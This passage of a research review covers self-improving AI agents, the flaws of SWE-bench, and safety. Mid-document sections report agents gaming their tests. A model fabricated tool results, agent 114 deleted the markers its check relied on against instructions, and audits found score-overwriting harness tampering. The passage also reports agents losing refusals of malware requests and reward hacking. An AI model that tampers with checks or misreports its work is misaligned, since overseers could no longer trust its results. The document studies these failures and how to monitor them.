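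Within Polyglot, the changes carried over from one programming language to others. In another run, Zhang and colleagues used only Python exercises, and the resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as one developed with exercises in all the languages.

So a company that used this method might have to repeat the search whenever it changed models, at least for some kinds of work. Or the next model might make the search unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues say recent models need less elaborate agent code on these benchmarks, but they expect harder work to still require tools, external memory and parallel attempts.

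### Coding scores since then

A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified was respectable for an open-source agent in the spring of 2025. By February 2026, the best reported score was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI, which created the benchmark in 2024, said in the same post that it would stop reporting scores on it and advised other companies to do the same.

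OpenAI had found that many of the tests reject correct solutions. Its engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct program that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for extra features. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics package, but its tests cover three.

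That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are all sound. A model that could solve every fair task but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best systems were already close to that, so higher scores might simply mean better guessing.

Models can also pass because they saw the answers in training. The tasks come from public projects, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact task details in at least some cases. Gemini could reproduce a task's wording and fix from its identification number alone.

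OpenAI's post gives four examples of tasks that models appear to remember, three from Django and one from Astropy. All four are among the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, though this doesn't prove that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seen them. Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that SWE-bench was in current models' training data, and they added Polyglot partly for that reason.

These faults cast more doubt on the scores themselves than on the improvement. The first and the best agent used the same model, with any fixes it had memorized, and faced the same unfair tests, so neither problem easily explains a rise from 20% to 50%. Memorization could still account for part of the rise, because the first agent lacked a decent editor for entering memorized fixes. The Polyglot results are a useful check because that benchmark is less well known.

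OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass. Lenient tests are a particular problem for a self-improving agent because it will keep a feature that passes them without doing the job. Objective hacking did occur in a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a different goal.

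Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to compare self-improving agents, although Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists two later systems that scored 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 tasks. Both used different models from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so their higher scores may owe more to the models than to better self-improvement methods. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the SWE-bench team's latest results because the AI companies had not produced them themselves. The team isolates the model's effect by giving every model the same small agent. A fair comparison of self-improving systems would instead give each system the same model and budget.

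## Agents that also rewrite how they improve themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent edit its own code but not the search around it, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) includes this limit in its definition of self-improvement. Some other researchers let the agent edit more of the improvement procedure, while others keep the procedure under human control and redesign it.

### Early self-editing programs

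STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (Eric Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), starts with a program that takes another program and a scoring rule, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. STOP then runs this program on its own code. Only the program's code changes, not the language model it calls.

Gödel Agent, by Xunjian Yin and colleagues, changes its own code while that code is running. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* that this lets the agent also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, describe STOP and Gödel Agent as the first experiments with agents that modify the code around their model.

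The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns and colleagues published in April 2025, edits its whole Python codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which the best agent so far makes the next one. One of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes an improvement, and another writes the code. The agent therefore makes its own proposals, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gets them by giving a fixed prompt to a separate model. People still set the tests and the rule for choosing the parent.

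When Wang and colleagues ran SICA on 60 SWE-bench tasks, its score rose from 40% to 50%. It then got stuck less than halfway through its budget because it kept sending the model more text than it could take in. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had code to handle this problem, but SICA had to rely on the failing agent to fix it.

### A program that contains its own improver

Jenny Zhang, first author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and colleagues at Meta and several universities presented a more general design in March 2026. *Hyperagents* argues that the older system could get better at improving itself only because it worked on coding, where the tests measure the same skill that self-modification needs. An agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't get better at editing its own program, and the fixed prompt for proposals, written by people for coding agents, would help it little.

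Zhang and her co-workers put a task agent and a modifying agent (the "meta agent" in the paper) in one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the work that the tests measure. The modifying agent can edit the whole program, including its own code. If a separate agent improved the modifying agent instead, something would then have to improve that separate agent.

The first hyperagent is very basic. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the answer. Its modifying agent has a command tool and a file editor, and is told to modify any part of the code. It is also told where to find earlier test results and how many rounds remain, but it gets no advice on what makes a good change.

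A round works much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the parent's modifying agent produces a changed copy of the whole program. The tests score only the task agent, so a child with a much better modifying agent but the same task agent gets the same score as its parent. Any benefit from the better modifying agent appears only in later generations.

The agents can't change the tests, the language model, the number of rounds or the time limit for each round. In the main experiments, they also can't change how the program draws parents. The researchers improved the draw themselves by replacing the fixed midpoint of 50% in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula with the average score of the three best agents in the archive. If that average is 80%, agents scoring 70% and 90% get factors of 0.27 and 0.73, instead of the 0.88 and 0.98 they would have got from the old formula.

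### Scores in coding, paper review and robotics

On the Polyglot coding exercises, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same models and 80 rounds. Their median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 38.0% and 30.7%, with a coding prompt that people had written for it.

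The researchers then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other jobs at once. One was paper review, in which the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The other was robotics, in which the agent writes a reward function, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions for walking forward, but in the final test it had to write one for getting the robot's body as high off the ground as possible.

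The table gives median scores on tasks that the agents hadn't seen. The robotics score measures how well the trained robot performs.

| Version of the system | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0% | 0.060 |
| Full system | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| The first modifying agent writes every change | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive: the newest agent is always the parent | 0% | 0.116 |
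| Darwin Gödel Machine with its coding prompt | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt that people adapted | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Existing human-made solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

In paper review, the score rose from 0% to 71.0%, but only about 20 of those 71 points come from telling good papers from bad ones. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that the first agent scored 0% because it didn't give its answer in the required format. An agent that always answered "accept" in the correct format would score roughly 50%, since in one run an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time.

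The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine is also a weak baseline here, because its prompt is aimed at better coding. The version with an adapted prompt is a fairer comparison. Hyperagents scored higher than that version in both jobs, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs per method, only a large and consistent difference would be. The results do show that the system can match a procedure that people designed for the job, without anyone designing one. That would save a lot of work for a company with many different jobs to automate.

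In robotics, the hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that led the robot to jump, while agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that only made it stand. Jumping is the better strategy because it gets the body higher, but the robot has to crouch first. If the robot is rewarded directly for its height, crouching lowers the reward, so it stands up as straight as it can and stays there.

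Keeping the first modifying agent throughout the run hurt the hyperagents' results far more than the equivalent change hurt the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which still improved by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 without the change. This supports the claim that the hyperagents' modifying agents improved. But the first one was unusually weak because it had almost no instructions. The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine better shows what a fixed procedure can do when people write it carefully, and its results came fairly close to the full system's.

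### What the modifying agents added

The hyperagents' modifying agents gradually wrote themselves the kind of guidance that people had written for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They added code that reads earlier test results, records each generation's scores and warns when one answer dominates. Some kept notes for later generations. One wrote that generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was more balanced at 61%. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The modifying agent attributed the drop to an overcorrection in the previous generation and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

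*Hyperagents* emphasises that nobody asked for these features, but the prompt did hint at them. For example, one agent planned bold changes while many rounds remained and cautious ones near the end, which it could do only because the researchers had told it how many rounds were left.

A run of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes), 33 million for making changes and the rest for tests. The researchers gave each version the same number of rounds but did not equalize computing power. An improved modifying agent can call the model more often within a round, so part of its advantage may come from working longer.

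### Carrying the skill to a new job

To test whether the modifying agents had learned a method general enough to help with a job they had never seen, the researchers used hyperagents from the paper review and robotics runs to develop graders for solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. A grader gives each solution one of four marks, and its score is the share of its marks that agree with those of human experts.

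They froze the modifying agent $M$ and let it make up to $k$ new task agents, starting from a task agent $A$. The measure is the best agent's gain in test score:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A'} S(A') - S(A)$$

Here $S$ is the test score and $A'$ is any of the new task agents, although the researchers picked the best one using a separate set of problems. If $A$ scores 10% and the best of 50 new agents scores 45%, imp@50 is 35 points.

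The experiment compared the first hyperagent with versions that carried over one or both parts from the earlier runs. Each row shows the gain in five runs, in percentage points.

| Part carried over | Gain after 50 rounds | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Modifying agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

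This is good evidence that the modifying agents had learned something general. They produced a large gain in all five runs, and the choice of starting task agent made little difference. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of zero on the same job.

It is harder to tell how much they had learned. The first math grader also scored 0% because of the answer format, so fixing the format accounts for some of the 62 points. Earlier experience gave the modifying agents a head start, but the benefit shrank with time. After 200 rounds of changes, agents with that experience reached 64.0% and those without it reached 61.0%, which was not a significant difference.

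Another experiment avoided the format problem by starting with ProofAutoGrader, a human-made grader. After 200 rounds with an experienced modifying agent, the score rose from 67.0% to 70.0% on the test problems, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the whole benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions but somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones. A gain of 3 or 4 points over a good human design is useful, and it is a more realistic guide to what the method adds to a working program than the 62-point gain.

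*Hyperagents* doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tasks and tests stayed the same.

### Letting the agents choose parents

A preliminary experiment also opened up the choice of parents. The program started by drawing parents at random, and the agents could rewrite the drawing rule. In every run they soon wrote a version of a well-known formula called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to the score $s$ of an agent with few children:

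$$s + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

$N$ is the total number of children in the archive, $n$ is the number this agent has, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With 50 children in the archive and $c = 0.2$, an agent with no children gets a bonus of about 0.40 and an agent with eight gets 0.13. The formula is in many textbooks, so the language model probably reproduced it from its training data.

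Averaged over paper review and robotics, the median score was 0.428 with parents chosen at random, 0.491 with parents chosen by the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the agents' rules varied in quality from run to run. On this evidence, letting agents control the search doesn't yet improve scores.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, a system that leaves its coding agent unchanged and improves only the rules for exploring. It improves these rules by trying them out in simulations built from records of earlier discoveries.

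### Choosing an agent by its descendants

People can also write a better rule for choosing parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine modifies its own code much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but it scores an agent by how well the agent and all its descendants perform. Its name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who called such a group a "clade".

Wang and colleagues call their measure clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. For an agent $a$, it is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

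$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

$C(a)$ is the final clade and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Nobody knows the final clade during the search, so the program uses an estimate. It adds up all the tests that the agent and its present descendants have taken and calculates the share they passed:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}$$

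Suppose agents A and B have two children each:

| | Agent A's clade | Agent B's clade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| First child | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Second child | 5 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| Total | 21 of 40 | 30 of 50 |
| Estimated CMP | 52.5% | 60.0% |

In a hypothetical case, agent A solves more tasks than agent B, but A's children are worse than A and B's are much better than B. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make A nearly three times as likely as B to be the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B.

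The estimate is an average over descendants, while the definition uses only the best one. Wang and colleagues reduce this difference by giving more tests to agents that do well, so strong descendants count for more in the average. The choice of parent is also partly random. The program draws a random number for each agent that tends to be close to its clade's success rate, then modifies the agent with the highest number. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so a new clade can still be chosen, and they vary less as the budget runs out.

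The Darwin Gödel Machine runs each new agent through a batch of tests immediately. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides at each step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on one more task, so an agent that fails its first few tasks uses little of the budget. The system creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no more than $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

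### How well the measure predicts, and what it gains

Wang and colleagues tested how well the measure each system uses to choose parents predicts the best score among an agent's descendants. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 0.44 for SICA and 0.78 for the new measure, where 1 would be perfect. These correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without weighting, they are 0.41, 0.44 and 0.51, so the new measure's lead is much smaller. On Polyglot, its lead is large with or without weighting. Each system also produced its own family tree, and the comparison would have been cleaner if all three measures had been applied to the same tree.

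In the main comparison, all three systems started with the same agent and could run up to 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

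The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lower computing time is a clearer advantage, although some of it comes from running many jobs in parallel instead of waiting for each batch to finish. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three methods, compared with $22,000 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine run. They used cheaper models and limited the number of tests, so the savings aren't all due to the new measure.

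A larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, excluding the tasks that also appear in Verified. It scored 40.1%, up from 34.8% for the first agent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to other tasks. The human-designed SWE-agent solved one task fewer with the same model, scoring 39.6%. Wang and colleagues call their result human-level, which seems fair for this kind of agent code. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search produced an agent that matched good human designs but wasn't clearly better.

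They also prove that a machine that knew the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score matters and that finding proofs takes no computation. The computation needed to find proofs is one of the main reasons nobody has built a Gödel machine, so the theorem applies to a much easier problem than Schmidhuber's. The estimate of CMP is also only a success rate, and it doesn't guarantee how future descendants will perform.

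One family of agents learned to make several attempts at a self-modification in a single step. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent can be seen as "self-motivated" to modify itself, but the code they publish adds a function that diagnoses errors and outputs a message that it "would attempt" to fix them, without fixing them. A person reviewing each change would have noticed this quickly, while the tests only measure whether the agent as a whole solves more tasks.

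### Making tools in the middle of a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does without the search. Its agent starts with about 100 lines of code and can only run commands. The prompt explains that the agent may write its own tools, which are small programs that it saves as files and then runs. After every step, a message asks whether a new or better tool would help.

Some of these tools would suit any task. One edits files and gives a warning if it can't find the text it should replace, which a standard editing command doesn't do. Others are useful for only one problem. To fix a bug in library software, the agent wrote a program that displays catalogue records in a readable form. An agent that had to choose all its tools in advance would probably not have thought of writing this program.

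On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the scores of four models by 3.2 to 4.8 points. The best result was 77.4% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, up from 74.2% for the same simple agent without the extra instructions. The change in average cost per task ranged from a one-cent decrease to a 12-cent increase.

Xia and colleagues also report 65.0%, with no search beforehand, on the set of 60 tasks where the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7%. But their agent started out stronger. With GPT-5 mini, the simple agent already solved 59.8% of the full benchmark before it made any tools, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether making tools is better than searching for good agent code.

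The tools apparently don't outlast the task. Xia and colleagues write that the agent starts each problem with only basic commands, and the catalogue program sits in a folder for temporary files. Ren and colleagues count only lasting changes as self-improvement, so by their definition this is adaptation. An engineer could easily turn this into self-improvement by saving the tools in a permanent folder and letting the agent reuse them on later tasks.

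### Changing the language model too

The systems in this group don't change the weights of their language models. Many of the models belong to companies that don't release the weights, so the agents couldn't have edited them directly. Wang and colleagues name editing weights as a next step and believe their search method would work for that too. SIA already edits both weights and agent code.

The Hyper Algorithm Design Agent (HADA) uses two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that HADA doesn't retrain. The first agent edits the instructions for itself and for the second agent. The second agent then rewrites a project that trains a small neural network to control an optimiser, a program that searches for the best solution to a mathematical problem. Yu and colleagues describe the whole project as editable source code, including the part that tests the optimiser. The agents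 can therefore change some of the testing, which *Hyperagents* deliberately avoided.

The table compares the main systems, with SEAL as an example of one that does change its own model.

| System | What it can edit | What people fixed | Tests | Do its model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its training data or training settings | Prompt, tests, selection rule, update rule | Questions about passages, ARC puzzles | Yes |
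| SICA | Its whole agent code, including the part that proposes changes | Choice of parent, tests | SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agent code | Prompt for proposals, choice of parent, tests | SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its agent code | Choice of parent by descendants, tests | SWE-bench Verified, Polyglot | No |
| Hyperagents | Its task agent and modifying agent | Choice of parent (except in one experiment), tests, number of rounds | Polyglot, paper review, robotics, math grading | No |
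| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, apparently for one task only | Prompt and working procedure | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro | No |
| HADA | Both agents' instructions and the optimiser project | Choice of parent, number of rounds | Mathematical optimisation problems | No, but it trains a separate network |

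## How self-modifying systems game their tests and lose safety training

A Gödel machine's proof has to account for every effect a change has on the machine's utility, while a test score reflects only what the test measures. If a system picks its best version by score, any change that raises the score counts as an improvement, whatever else the change does.

Objective hacking is easy in code because a single edit can pass a program's tests and still violate what the programmer asked for, as *SpecBench* (2026) points out. Even without such hacking, a system's test score can rise while an untested behavior gets worse, such as refusing requests for malware.

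### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues saw objective hacking in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. They had noticed that in very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up its tool use, writing out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that all six tests of a Django fix had passed, though no test had run. They designed the experiment to stop this.

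The system tested each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks and averaged the scores. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point if the log showed no invented tool use. An agent that passed this check could earn up to 1 more point if the model used tools in every call. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them.

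Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried fixes such as deleting a reported result when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as an honest partial solution. That seems fair, although the missing test still hasn't been run after the false report is deleted.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers that the check used, against instructions. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

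Nothing in the experiment shows that the agent set out to cheat. Its new code records tool use in a more structured format, which a programmer might suggest for good reasons. The change raised the score either way. Agent 114 had the highest score in the run, and people had to read the code to see that agent 96 was better.

Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but didn't report rates. Hiding a check therefore seems to help, but it didn't stop agent 114, because the check relied on markers in code that the agent could edit.

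### Tampering in the main runs

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) set out to find how common such changes are. They had a language model search the published records of several self-improving systems for edits that compromise how a system runs, scores, selects, records or passes on its versions. In their example, a large and mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 100% before the program saves the result.

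The auditing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of the hyperagents' rounds. Many of these edits survived into the final best agents, which contained an average of 3.5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 for the hyperagents, including some from the first ten rounds.

These figures probably overestimate cheating. Wang and colleagues checked only a sample of Luna's real-world findings by hand. In an earlier test on changes where they had planted both tampering and harmless lookalikes, Luna found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the lookalikes. But a real change can contain many edits. With ten harmless edits and a 6.3% chance of a false alarm on each, Luna would flag something in 48% of clean changes. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than lookalikes do, but nobody knows how many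 fewer.

The definition of tampering is also broad, covering edits whether or not they raised the score, incomplete records, and results attributed to the wrong version. Some of these cases may just be sloppy programming, but they can still do harm if a model uses the faulty record to propose its next change.

An attacker could also exploit the dependence on scores by poisoning a benchmark. In experiments with systems including the Darwin Gödel Machine, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that this can lead agents to write vulnerable code on unrelated tasks, and that the fault persists in later generations.

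### Safety that no score measured

A system can lose its safety training without any tampering. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call unintended harm from self-improvement "misevolution". They looked for it in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers). They didn't test SEAL or the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the systems they tested change the same parts.

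The table shows some of their results before and after self-improvement, and with a remedy where they tried one. Higher is safer in every row except SEAgent's.

| Part that changes | System and model | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | – |
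| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |

Absolute-Zero is the system most similar to SEAL. Its model writes coding problems for itself and trains on its attempts to solve them, while a program checks the answers. The smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before this training and only one afterwards.

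The losses on HarmBench, a set of 400 varied harmful requests, were smaller, ranging from 4.5 to 7.8 points across four models. All four models got worse, though the smallest drop could be chance. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, they found that safety declined gradually. The problems the model wrote contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful training data wouldn't have prevented the decline.

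The models weren't very safe to begin with, and the experiment doesn't show that training on self-written problems is worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken safety training. But an engineer can mix examples of refusals into ordinary training data, which is harder when a system writes its own data.

SEAgent operates a computer and trains on practice tasks that get harder as it improves. One test was a request for help putting a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained one began the task. The rate of unsafe completions rose in eight of the ten test categories, with the largest rise for phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%. It fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHAs, which are meant to keep out automated programs. There were only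 140 tests, so each category has few cases and the overall rise is more reliable than the figure for any one category.

AFlow searches for a better workflow without changing the model's weights. After 20 rounds on programming exercises, the best workflow wrote three independent solutions and had the model select among them. The selection step could favour more detailed answers, which may do more damage when the task is writing malware. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent also chooses among several solutions, but mainly by test results, so the effect may not carry over, though it would be worth checking.

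### New tools and old memories

To test tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and the agent could save the program it wrote as a tool. The second called for a similar tool where security mattered. For instance, the new archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files.

Across eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the 25 pairs. About half of these failures came from flaws in the saved tool and half from careless use of a sound one. The experiment shows how one mistake can become permanent, but it doesn't show that reusing tools makes an agent less safe, because it had no comparison group that wrote new code for every task.

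Agents were even worse at rejecting other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 27 of 371 times, or 7.3%. When the prompt told the same model to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time, so most of the original failures came from not checking.

Changing weights, rewriting a workflow and adding a tool all modify the system in a fairly strict sense, although in AFlow a human-written search program directs the changes. Saving notes to memory is different, because it doesn't retrain the agent's model or rewrite its program.

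Yet the largest drop in the table came from memory. SE-Agent, which is unrelated to SEAgent, worked on 50 SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its model refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code without these notes in its prompt, but only 87 with them. The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because the model didn't always write working malware when it failed to refuse.

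In another memory experiment, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but now harmed the user or the company. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models made such choices 71.8% of the time, and they never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these memories by hand to reward a bad habit, so the experiment shows how easily misleading experience sways a model but gives little evidence of how often an agent would acquire such experience.

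A simulated customer service agent did acquire it. Over 100 rounds of conversation, its behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how often. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since used Shao and colleagues' measure of successful attacks in its tests of memory and tools.

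The remedies in the table are simple. For the weights, Shao and colleagues added a short round of safety training afterwards, which recovered almost three quarters of the loss. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they told the model to pay attention to safety when it combined answers. These two instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals, which still left the agent much less safe than before.

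### What the safeguards would catch

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. They also restricted network access, set strict time limits, confined the changes to the agent's own code and coding benchmarks, and kept an archive that lets people trace and undo every change. They monitored the agents' scores and code and didn't use them for real development work. They are confident that their work was "never unsafe", but say that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

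The sandbox would stop an agent from deleting the researchers' files or attacking another machine. It wouldn't detect agent 114, which did no damage outside its own code. It also wouldn't reveal that an agent had become more willing to write malware, unless somebody asked for malware. The agent would still be more willing if a company later used it outside the sandbox.

Time limits stop endless loops and runaway costs. They don't protect against objective hacking, because removing a few markers takes no longer than any other edit. They also apply to each execution separately, so they don't limit what builds up over 80 rounds.

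The limits on scope are more useful. In the main experiment, they kept the official tests out of the agents' reach, which rules out the crudest ways to cheat. But in the side experiment, the researchers protected the checking functions and left the markers those functions used as evidence in code that the agent could edit.

Someone who read the archive could find all of these changes. The main run made fewer than six changes a day, so one programmer could have read them all. But Zhang and colleagues say that the system evaluates changes "without any human intervention", so other agents may have inherited a bad change before anyone finds it. Undoing the change then means repairing or discarding those agents as well.

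A cheaper option is to have another model read each change before the system builds on it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger relative of Luna, found 86.7% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless lookalikes. At the prices they report, using Sol to read all 80 changes would cost well under $100, a tiny fraction of the run's cost. Sol would still miss some tampering, and a person would have to sort out the false alarms. If the system also used Sol's verdict as part of the score, its agents might evolve to make changes that Sol overlooks.

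"Never unsafe" seems reasonable if it means the agents posed no danger to the outside world, since they were isolated, nobody deployed them, and the most likely harm was a misleading result. The claim has less support if it describes the agents themselves. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour, but their main experiments measured only coding. They could have given the first agent and the best agent the same few hundred harmful requests and compared how often each refused, which would have added little to the run. Shao and colleagues recommend this kind of test before any modified part goes into use, and a human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety rules.

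### Aiming self-modification at safety

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-modification could also make AI safer if the tests rewarded safety. Agent 96 is some evidence for this, since it reduced invented tool use without cheating. But agent 114, which came from the same run and was scored the same way, did cheat, so agents can hack safety scores too.

Stronger evidence comes from a system that wasn't designed to become safer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which the company Weco AI built to improve a research agent's code. The agent sees one set of scores while it works on a task, but AIDE² uses results on hidden data to decide whether to keep a new version. A trick that improves only the visible scores therefore doesn't help a version get accepted. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 changes and accepted seven.

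The researchers then tested the agents for objective hacking, which they call reward hacking, on a task that had not been used to select them: writing faster versions of small programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then put it into a larger program to check whether the speedup was real. The first agent hacked the measure in 55% of 38 cases, and the final one in 32%. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years did so in 39%.

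The number of cases fell from 21 to 12, which is encouraging given that nobody had selected for a reduction. The lead over the human-built agent is only three cases and could easily be chance. The company was also testing its own system, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which of the changes produced the improvement. One candidate is a change that a person could have made quickly. The agent added an instruction to its own prompts reminding the model that hidden data will determine the final score.

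The agent also added a rule to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores. When the researchers checked the rule on their later tests, they found it had never changed a choice. Code that looks like a safeguard may do nothing, so a reviewer would have to test it as well as read it. Srikanth and colleagues describe the evolved agents as complex and difficult to interpret, which makes such reviews harder.

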